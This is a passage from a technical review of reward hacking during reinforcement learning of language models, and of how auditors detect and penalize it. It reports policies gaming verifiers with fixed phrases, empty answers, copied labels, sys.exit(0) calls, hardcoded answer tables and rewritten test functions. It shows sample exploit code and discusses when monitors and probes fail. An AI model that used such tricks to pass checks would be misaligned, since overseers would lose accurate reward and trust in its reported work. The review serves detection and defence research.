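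They tested the measure on OLMo with three-word phrases. From 10,240 outputs of the untrained model, they collected phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs and discarded any with non-alphabetic tokens, which left 149. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive C and for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one, with the phrase as the planted trigger. The runs lasted up to 300 steps, and 18 hit a time limit first. Four of them show the pattern:

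| Phrase | Initial frequency | C | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Correct solutions that use the phrase when adding |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeating the prompt without answering |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Correct solutions that contain the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct solutions without the phrase |

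Frequent phrases led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when C was positive. Less frequent phrases died out when C was negative. When C was positive, they also tended to lead to a plateau, because they spread along with correct solutions.

The toy model predicts that "Let me verify" should have spread, because the phrase earns the reward every time, so s is above q and p should grow. It probably didn't spread because q changed during training. As the policy learned to add, honest attempts came to succeed about 90% of the time, which would have removed most of the phrase's advantage. An exploit therefore has to spread before honest learning catches up, so its starting frequency matters even if it earns the reward on every task.

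The same race may explain the results when the researchers rewarded "python" only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models ignored the exploit. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but C uses only the ideal verifier's judgments, so it doesn't depend on how often the real verifier rewards the word. A simpler explanation is that s was about 0.5, which is higher than an untrained policy's success rate of 20% but not higher than a trained one's.

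Even the less frequent phrases were easy to find. A phrase that appears in 5% of outputs will appear in about 13 of the 256 outputs in a step. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during its run, and training went much as it did with a correct verifier.

### Which kinds of exploit the experiments cover

The trigger words and phrases are output-level exploits, because the same text passes on every sum. Another planted error shows that output-level exploits aren't always easy to learn. The verifier accepted any output whose length fell within a certain interval, so a single text of the right length would have passed on every sum. In most of these runs, the verifier still accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout training. Hitting a length interval is apparently harder for a policy to learn than opening with "Certainly".

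The verifier that accepts answers within 10% allows something closer to a strategy-level exploit, since the acceptable wrong numbers differ from sum to sum. Models learned to exploit it quickly, and by about step 50 it accepted nearly all their wrong answers. But estimating a sum is a weaker form of the skill that training was already reinforcing, so a high k is unsurprising. Halving the interval to accept errors on only one side of the true value made the final results worse, even though the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

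The experiments don't show whether a policy that copies one task's answers becomes more likely to copy another's, because the sums came with no assertions to read and no files to open. The tasks were also nearly identical in form, which should make any behaviour carry over more easily than it would from `sum_even` to `reverse`. No run contained two competing exploits, so the study also doesn't show whether a policy with both options would learn the exit call before it learned to copy.

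## Which exploits models have learned in training

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise correct verifier. Other teams trained policies against an AI judge, a puzzle checker or a test suite that already had flaws. One team deliberately left two exploits open.

| Exploit | Kind | Policy | Verifier | Training | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase (Zhao and colleagues) | Output-level | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | One pass over 30,000 questions | 1 |
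| Empty output (Li and colleagues) | Output-level | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B as judge | 500 steps | 20 |
| Repeated puzzle labels (Helff and colleagues) | Probably strategy-level | Olmo 3 7B | Label checker | About 500 steps | 1 |
| Ordinary bugs (Zhang) | Instance-specific | Three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | MBPP's original tests | 400 steps | 5 per model |
| Early exit or hardcoding (Jose and Stastny) | One of each | Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect unit tests | 24 steps | 5 |

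### One phrase for every question

Zhao and colleagues began studying "master keys" after one of their training runs failed. They trained the policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. The policy wrote four responses to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B compared them with a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy diverged sharply from the initial model.

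The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 questions from another part of the same dataset:

| Response | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| "Thought Process:" | 94.26% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 3.00% |
| Eleven similar openers | 1.98% |

The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. This is a clear output-level exploit, and it carried over to questions outside the training set. But a single failed run can't show how often such training fails. The paper plots a healthy run for comparison and doesn't say how many runs the team tried.

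In the later probe, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 87.8% of MATH questions, "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 86.1%, and "Solution" on 88.6%. A policy could have earned about the same reward with any of them, so the judge's acceptance rates don't explain why one phrase became dominant.

The toy model from the discussion of learnability suggests an explanation. Give each option i its own number θ_i, and make its probability p_i proportional to e^{θ_i}. If the option earns the reward at rate s_i and the policy's average reward is R, the gradient for θ_i is p_i(s_i − R). For two exploits that always pass, the gap between them changes at this rate:

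$$\frac{d(\theta_1-\theta_2)}{dt} = (p_1-p_2)(1-R)$$

Training widens the more common exploit's lead until the average reward reaches 1. Suppose a judge treats two phrases identically, and a policy starts with one in 2% of its outputs and the other in 1%. Its honest attempts always fail. By the time the policy exploits the judge in 99% of its outputs, the first phrase appears in 97% and the second in about 2%, so the first has gone from twice as common as the second to about fifty times as common.

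The winning exploit may have won because the model happened to write it most often at the start of training. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model wrote each phrase, so this is only a possible explanation for the run.

### Empty answers

Li and colleagues repeated their experiment enough times to show how much runs vary. They trained the small Qwen policy with GRPO on 500 MATH problems. Each step used four problems with four outputs each, and a run produced 8,000 outputs in total. Ten runs used the original Qwen3-30B judge, and ten used a version they had hardened by fine-tuning it on the strings they had discovered. They then did the same with GSM8K.

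| Problems and judge | Runs with at least 200 false positives | Mean false positives | Median | Share of rewarded outputs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 5 of 10 | 655 | 168 | 52.5% |
| MATH, hardened | 0 of 10 | 42 | 40 | 87.9% |
| GSM8K, original | 3 of 10 | 665 | 86 | 78.6% |
| GSM8K, hardened | 0 of 10 | 27 | 17 | 96.7% |

The paper calls a run "collapsed" if it has at least 200 false positives, which is only 2.5% of its outputs. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of their rewarded outputs were correct. The third had 5,629, and its responses averaged zero words by the end. An auditor who reads "3 of 10 collapsed" might wrongly assume that all three runs were like the third.

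The difference between 3 runs in 10 and 0 in 10 could also be chance (p ≈ 0.11, one-sided exact test). The false-positive counts are stronger evidence for hardening, with p = 0.0006 on GSM8K and p = 0.0002 on MATH in the researchers' test.

Across the 20 runs with the original judge, the policy earned 13,190 false positives, and 11,594 of them (88%) were empty outputs. The worst GSM8K run supplied 43% of the total, so the 88% reflects a few bad runs more than a typical one. Another 33 outputs on MATH repeated the word "Assistant", and more than 200 on GSM8K contained text like "You are a helpful assistant". Some of the remaining 10% or so may be correct answers in an unusual form, because the researchers' check looks only for the reference answer in the text or for a matching number.

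The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty outputs across its 20 runs, even though the strings used to train it didn't cover that exploit. Two of its ten MATH runs still ended with responses averaging under 30 words. The small policy can therefore drift towards very short outputs even when they earn little reward, which may be how it first produced an empty one.

The researchers also changed the policy and the judge:

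- A Qwen2.5-7B policy with the original judge had 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three MATH runs. The paper concludes that the larger policy exploits the judge less, and 85% of its rewarded outputs were indeed correct. But the median run with the small policy had 168 false positives, so typical runs of the two produced similar numbers. The counts don't show whether the larger policy's false positives were empty.
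- With General-Verifier as the judge, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the outputs in each run were false positives. The policy's solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and the verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and accepted it.
- With Omni-Judge, the small policy's training did not collapse, even without hardening.

The General-Verifier exploit is hard to classify. The unfinished solutions differ from problem to problem, which suggests a procedure such as "start solving and stop early". But the missing answer alone may trigger the flaw, in which case one unfinished solution would pass on many problems. Submitting a few of the unfinished solutions for other problems would show whether this is the case.

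A bad result on a static test does not always predict a bad training run, as Omni-Judge shows. Strings from other models had together fooled it on nearly every mathematics question. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy never produced those strings, so GRPO could not reinforce them, though a different policy might produce them.

### Repeated labels in logic puzzles

The best evidence that models learn a strategy-level exploit in training comes from the train puzzles. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B that had not yet had RLVR. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary checker, which accepts a list of the puzzle's own labels, and the other using the checker that renames the trains and cars. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout training.

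In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If every output earns either 0 or 10, that gap means about 35% of outputs were shortcuts. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

The early agreement between the scores suggests that shortcuts were rare at first and that training made them common. If puzzles seldom repeated, the policy must have generalized the shortcuts across puzzles, which corresponds to a k well above zero in the toy model. Each verifier was used in only one run, though, so the turning point at step 250 may be specific to that run.

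It is also slightly uncertain whether this exploit is strategy-level. Repeating a puzzle's labels should produce different text for each puzzle. But in a shortcut that the paper quotes from GPT-5 mini, the eastbound trains are `train0` to `train9`, in order. If other puzzles of the same size also number their eastbound trains first, the same list would pass on all of them, and an auditor should classify the exploit as output-level. This could be checked easily by testing the list from one puzzle on others.

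Results from two released models are consistent with the training runs. In the renaming test, Olmo 3.1 32B took 13 shortcuts, while Olmo 3 32B, which had a shorter period of the same kind of training, took none. This is weak evidence, since 13 is a small number and the longer training may have changed other things too. Olmo 3.1 also solved 81% of the easiest puzzles, compared with 99% for Olmo 3.

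### Bugs that weak tests miss

Zhang trained three small models (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B) on 250 MBPP tasks. The reward came from MBPP's original tests in half of the runs and from the extra tests in the other half. Both halves used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of training. Zhang registered the main predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

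With the original tests, Qwen's false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded outputs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The trend was also flat for Llama, and it fell slightly for DeepSeek. (Elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's overall share as 8.82%, possibly because it averages over outputs there and over tasks here.)

The number of wrong programs that pass can rise even if their share of all passes stays flat. If a policy's pass rate rises from 50% to 60% and 15% of passes are still wrong, wrong programs that pass go from 7.5% to 9% of all outputs. The pass rate rose in all 15 runs, so the policies probably earned more rewards for wrong code as they trained, while their rewards for correct code grew in roughly the same proportion.

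GRPO did reinforce the bugs. Depending on the model, between 11.9% and 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program had only wrong ones among the passes. The whole positive advantage in such a group goes to wrong code. Zhang gives several findings that help explain why the share still didn't grow:

- A correct and a wrong program that pass in the same group have the same advantage.
- On the leakiest tasks, 94.6% of the rewarded outputs in groups with mixed results were already wrong, which leaves the share little room to rise.
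- The untrained models were already making the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the characteristic wrong result was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.

The bugs also have little in common with one another, which fits the toy model with k near zero, although the experiment didn't measure k.

The weak tests inflated Qwen's training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little measurable harm to its coding ability. On new tasks, the Qwen policies trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

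To check whether 400 steps was too short, Zhang ran DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps with three seeds each. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow for either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, since the test would usually detect a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run. For Llama, the test would miss a four-point rise about 63% of the time. Both results are for small models on short tasks, and Zhang notes that in other studies exploitation has often grown during training.

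A scan of the false positives in all three models found no signs of deliberate exploits. Like the leakiness audit, however, it would have missed an early exit that passed both sets of tests.

### A policy with two exploits to choose from

Jose and Stastny come closest to testing the early exit directly against hardcoding. Their system prompt gives hints about both, an idea they took from MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025).

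By the last of the 24 steps, the policies exploited the verifier almost 100% of the time on average. This average leaves out runs that never learned to exploit it, so it overstates how reliably training produces the behaviour. With four problems per step, 24 steps cover 96 of the 103 problems, so the policy sees each problem about once. It must have applied what it learned on earlier problems to later ones, with help from the hints, because it couldn't have learned a separate exploit for each problem by trial and error.

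The main results combine the two exploits into a single rate. If nearly all the passing programs call `sys.exit(0)`, the experiment is another example of an output-level exploit becoming dominant. If nearly all contain a table of expected values, it is strong evidence that a strategy-level exploit can spread within 24 steps. Counting the exit calls among the passing programs would show which happened.

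Even that count wouldn't show which kind is easier to learn. In the extended toy model, suppose updates carry over between tasks at rate c₁ for the exit call and c₂ for hardcoding. Each exploit's θ then grows at rate c_i p_i(1 − R), and the exploit with the larger starting value of c × p wins. The order and wording of the hints could decide which one that is. For example, if the prompt leads the policy to try the exit call in 6% of its first outputs and hardcoding in 2%, the exit call wins unless updates for hardcoding carry over more than three times as well.

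In a related experiment, the researchers first trained the same model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. In four later runs, the model learned to exploit the tests faster and more reliably, usually within 10 to 15 steps. They attribute this to both the documents' factual descriptions of the exploits and their positive tone. The experiment doesn't show whether the documents helped one exploit more than the other.

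Some coding environments also let the policy rewrite the evaluator, an exploit that Zhang attributes to experiments by Wu and Tang (2026). This exploit can be output-level or strategy-level, so an auditor who records only that the model modified the tests can't tell which kind it was. Replacing the scoring function with `return True` is output-level, because the edit is the same on every task. Writing new assertions that match the policy's own wrong answers is strategy-level, because the edit has to change with the task.

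### What can be compared across the runs

The conditions differ in ways that could easily affect the results:

| Exploit | Hint in the prompt | Frequency before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought Process:" | None reported | Not reported | 94% of outputs |
| Empty output | None | Not reported | Below the 200 mark in 12 of 20 runs; 70% false positives in the worst |
| Repeated puzzle labels | None reported | Apparently low | Gap of 3.5 points out of 10 |
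| Ordinary bugs | None | Already near the final share | Share flat or falling |
| Early exit or hardcoding | Both described | Not given in the main results | Almost 100% in runs that learned to exploit |

In these runs, policies learned output-level exploits and, very probably, a strategy-level one, and both kinds can go from rare to common during training. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a copying exploit just because its output changes every time. Training also kept rewarding the instance-specific bugs, but their share of the rewards didn't grow.

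The runs don't show that policies learn output-level exploits faster. The label-copying run needed about 250 steps before the scores separated, and the average number of false positives in the empty-output runs on MATH passed 200 near step 200. But the policies differ greatly in size, a "step" covers a different amount of work in each setup, and a few extreme runs dominate the MATH average. If hardcoding turns out to be the main exploit in Llama 3.3 70B, a strategy-level exploit would be the one learned fastest, though that policy had the advantage of a hint.

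None of these experiments matched the two kinds of exploit on starting frequency. A fair test could use one set of Python tasks where both exploits are possible, and adjust the prompt until the untrained policy tries each equally often. It would then need several training runs in each of three conditions: only the exit call works, only hardcoding works, or both work. The matching has to be precise. If the untrained policy uses an exploit in 10 of 1,000 outputs, the 95% interval for its true frequency is about 0.5% to 1.8%. That is wide enough to miss a twofold difference like the one that determines which exploit prevails in the toy model. With 100 uses in 10,000 outputs, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

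## Detecting each kind of exploit during training

The reward curve comes from the verifier that the policy may be exploiting, so an auditor also needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on that verifier. For the 200 Python tasks, the auditor can randomly sample rewarded programs at every step, run them on new inputs in a second process, and plot the pass rate beside the reward. If 5% of the rewarded programs fail this check, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. Gupta and Joshi recommend plotting a similar pair of curves and measuring the verifier's false-positive rate on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

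In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) kept a second score of this kind for every output. Their policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. An exact calculation showed which features mattered. One training verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant features as well didn't lower the score. After 150 steps, this verifier's score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

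A perfect reward is weaker evidence of an exploit when there is no second score to compare it with. When the verifier checked only the decision, the reward reached its maximum almost at once and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal, but the policy was stating the right decision.

A gap between the two curves shows how much of the reward is false, but not whether that reward came from an early exit, copied answers or a collection of bugs.

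### Repetition, length and KL divergence

Suppose two runs on the Python tasks begin with honest solutions. One ends with the early exit on every task and the other with copied answers. For the four tasks in the transfer matrix, the lines inside the functions would be:

```python
# Honest
return sum(range(2, n + 1, 2))
return sum(c in "aeiouAEIOU" for c in s)
return n % 10
return s[::-1]

# Early exit, the same on every task
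import sys; sys.exit(0)

# Copied answers
return {1: 0, 5: 6, 7: 12}[n]
return {"audio": 4, "sky": 0}[s]
return {47: 7, 120: 0}[n]
return {"abc": "cba", "no": "on"}[s]
```

A log of these programs would contain:

| Measurement | Honest | Early exit | Copied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different lines across the four tasks | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average length in characters | 24.3 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Tasks passed, visible assertions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
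| Tasks passed, new inputs in a second process | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Assertions whose input and expected value both appear in the line | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Counting the different lines exposes the early exit but not the copied answers, which vary as much as honest code. Length exposes neither, because the honest solutions are already short. Length is more useful when honest outputs contain long reasoning, as in the collapsed runs, where responses shrank to a phrase or to nothing. But it would not drop if a policy reasoned at length and then copied the answers.

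The auditor should compare outputs across tasks, because repetition within one task is weak evidence of any exploit. Four attempts at `sum_even` can all contain the same table of copied answers, but four correct attempts at `last_digit` can also all read `return n % 10`. Counting short phrases as well as whole outputs helps detect exploits such as including the word "Certainly".

The check in the last row of the table is a simple way to look for hardcoding. It misses the program that reads expected values from its own file, but the one in the first row would catch it.

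KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. If an exploit's share of outputs goes from p₀ to p, that change alone contributes:

$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

An exploit that grows from 1% to 99% of outputs contributes 4.5, and one that starts at 10% contributes 2.2. The formula depends on how common the exploit was at the start, not on whether its text is constant. A sharp rise can accompany an output-level collapse, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, but copying could produce the same rise. Honest learning also moves the policy away from the initial model.

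In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on math questions that began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID, and another on questions without it. The first model learned to copy the answers, but response length and KL changed similarly in both runs.

Tracking length also failed to reveal the exploit in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, where the number of cited features rose to 7.5 and 8.6 out of ten while word counts stayed unremarkable. The researchers had predicted the extra citations before training, so they knew to count them. Logs of this kind work best when the auditor has a specific exploit in mind.

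### Language models that read transcripts

A language model can look for many exploits at once by reading what the policy wrote and did. In *EvilGenie*, an AI judge was highly effective at recognizing unambiguous exploits. Adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much weaker results on longer and subtler transcripts. Its benchmark has 517 synthetic coding sessions, 268 with an exploit and 249 without, averaging about 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. Detectors read the sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

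GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single sessions and 63% in groups of ten. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for exploited sessions with the F1 for honest ones. The paper also describes the 63% as the share of exploits found, which is a different quantity. The sessions are split so evenly between exploited and honest that random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% is poor. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest session but missed most of the exploits. Comparing ten sessions raised Claude's score by 34 points.

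When a detector flags a session, a separate score measures whether it also describes the right kind of exploit. The score ranges from 0.6 to 0.95 for "syntactic" exploits, which manipulate the mechanics of testing, and from 0.0 to 0.4 for "semantic" ones, which satisfy a requirement while defeating its purpose. Both ranges are averages over groups of one, five and ten, so they don't isolate the effect of comparison. The low range therefore isn't evidence that comparison doesn't help with semantic exploits, though it could look that way because Gupta and Joshi cite it next to the rise from 45% to 63%.

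The two categories also don't correspond to output-level and strategy-level exploits. Replacing a test with `assert True` and returning answers from a lookup table both count as syntactic.

Comparing tasks should help most in detecting exploits that produce constant outputs. Even a monitor that can't interpret an exit call could flag ten identical ones across ten tasks. Copied tables differ from task to task, but the monitor could check each one against its own task's assertions. Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark can't confirm this, because it contains deliberately varied scenarios and its results don't separate the two kinds of exploit.

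The gain in their experiment may have come from showing the detectors honest work alongside the exploits. Detectors described exploits more accurately as the share of honest sessions in a group rose from 25% to 90%. Late in a run, a successful exploit may leave no honest outputs for comparison, so the auditor should save some from the initial policy and include them in each group.

### Penalizing or removing flagged outputs

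An open-source benchmark of training interventions tested what happens when a monitor's verdicts affect the updates. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote code for medium and hard LeetCode problems, and a function called `run_tests()` graded it. The policy could replace this function by defining its own, though the prompt didn't mention this. It did so, or tried to, in 0.09% of outputs before training. In every run without an intervention, the policy learned the exploit in about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained policies used it on 79% of test problems. The test prompts used other names for the function, so the policies hadn't just memorized `run_tests`.

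The researchers tried two interventions, penalties and screening, with three runs for each setup. A penalty cancels the reward for passing the tests when the monitor flags an output, while screening leaves flagged outputs out of the update. With perfect labels, penalties reduced exploitation to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both left the policy better at coding than training without the loophole did.

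Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results:

- An activation probe that was right about 80% of the time prevented the exploit in all three runs with a penalty. With screening, one run learned it.
- An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits but was only about 50% accurate overall, because it also flagged a lot of honest code. The penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned the exploit. Both interventions reduced what the policy learned about coding.
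- Artificially lowering the perfect monitor's accuracy to 90% let one penalty run learn the exploit, and the average rate over three runs was 15%.

A monitor that catches 90% of exploits can still fail because of how the rewards are set. Correctly formatted code earned 0.5, and passing the tests added 3. An exploit earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, or 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An ordinary wrong answer earned only 0.5, so training could still favour the exploit. If the monitor catches a share c of exploits, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 3/c, or about 3.33 when c is 0.9, to bring the average reward for exploits below 0.5.

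Monitors also need repeated checks against reliable labels. In the runs that learned the exploit, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps, but there were too few such runs to be sure of the cause.

The benchmark uses a single count for output-level replacements of the test function, such as a bare `return`, and strategy-level ones, such as tests written to fit the policy's own wrong answer. So the results don't show whether any monitor suppressed one kind better than the other.

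### How much reasoning the reward needs

Wang and colleagues detect exploits by measuring how early in its reasoning a policy can already earn the reward:

1. Save the reasoning that the policy wrote before an answer.
2. Cut it off at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. Make the policy answer at each point, and score the answers with the training verifier. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
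4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose a policy that solves a hard problem honestly never succeeds with half of its reasoning or less, succeeds half the time with 75% of it, and always succeeds with all of it. If we join these points with straight lines, the area under them is 0.25. A policy that copies a visible answer can earn the reward with any amount of its reasoning, which gives an area of 1.

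The early exit and copied answers should both score near 1 on the Python tasks, because the policy has everything it needs for either before it starts reasoning. The off-by-one bug would probably score like an honest solution, since the policy still has to work out most of the answer. But an honest solution to a task as easy as `last_digit` could also score near 1. Wang and colleagues therefore use the initial policy's average score as a threshold and flag answers that score higher after training.

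Their experiments include both kinds of flaw. Copying a leaked answer is strategy-level. They also trained policies with a mathematics verifier that accepted any negative number and a code verifier that accepted any program containing `else`. These flaws are output-level because a fixed answer such as −1 would pass on nearly every question, even though the trained policy often put a minus sign before its own answer, which varied between questions.

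When the researchers compared answers to questions with and without a leaked solution, their measure reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for an AI monitor that read the reasoning. In code, the measure scored 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. The measure also did better than the monitor on the negative-number exploit, where the written reasoning looked almost normal. In further tests where only part of the mathematics data had a flaw, the measure's F1 score quickly rose above 0.8 once the policy began to exploit the flaw.

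This is fairly good evidence that one measurement can detect both kinds of exploit. A high score doesn't show which kind is present, but a transfer test on the flagged outputs would.

The method works by cutting the model's reasoning, so it can't test a model that writes none. With the `else` flaw, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped writing reasoning, and the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. The shortest output-level exploits are the likely causes of this problem, but they are also the easiest to see in logs of repetition and length. A policy that already exploits the verifier before training is harder to catch, because it raises the detection threshold.

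### Activation probes

An activation probe looks for exploits in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game an evaluation. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two copies by their activations at each word or word fragment, then averaged the results over each response.

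The probe was tested on model copies fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking data. Its classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 across three model families. But the probe's training labels were based on which copy wrote each response, not on whether the response was a reward hack, so the probe may have learned partly to recognize the effects of the fine-tuning data. The models were also trained on examples rather than with a reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the probe would perform during RLVR.

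In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a probe during reinforcement learning. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair described taking a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut direction" and used the other 20 to check it.

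The policies could rewrite the function that tested their LeetCode solutions. For about ten steps, they often replaced its assertions with new ones that their own code failed. They then made honest attempts for a while, and from about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements, which pass whatever the code does. The print statements don't have to change with the task, so most of the successful exploits were probably output-level. When an output that used the exploit was randomly paired with one that didn't, the first scored higher on the shortcut direction about 97% of the time.

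Wu and Tang then used the score to reduce rewards. If an output is z standard deviations above its group's average, its reward r becomes:

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)\qquad \text{for } z>0$$

With α = 2, any output with an above-average score has its positive reward turned negative. For example, a reward of 3.5 with z = 1 becomes −1.6. Outputs with below-average scores keep their full reward, even if the whole group used the exploit.

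| Training method | Phi-4-mini, exploit rate | Llama 3.2 3B, exploit rate | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
| Suppress the direction while writing | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Reward reduced by the formula | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

The improvement is large, but a quarter of Phi-4-mini's outputs still used the exploit, and training without the loophole gave a better coding score of 15.2%. Anyone reproducing the method should check which token's activations to use, because the paper specifies the last token of the prompt, which would give every output in a group the same score. The experiments presumably used the last token of the output.

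None of these experiments shows that a probe carries over from constant outputs to procedures:

| Probe | Trained on | Tested on | Carry-over to procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Responses from the ordinary and reward-hacking copies | Copies trained on mixtures of the same data | Not tested; results not split by kind |
| Wu and Tang | Sentences about shortcuts outside coding | Rewriting the test function | Not tested; exploits mostly constant |
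| Probe in the intervention benchmark | Exploits of `run_tests()` and other responses | More exploits of `run_tests()` | Not tested; both kinds under one label |

Wu and Tang's probe seems the most likely to generalize, because its training sentences contained no code and no examples of the exploit. They applied it only to rewriting the tests and left other exploits to future work.

Researchers could use the Python tasks to test whether a probe trained on one kind of exploit detects another. They could train the probe on early exits and honest solutions, then measure how well it separates copied answers from honest solutions on held-out tasks. If the probe had learned only to recognize an exit call, it would do no better than chance. Training on copied answers and testing on early exits would show whether detection also transfers in the other direction.
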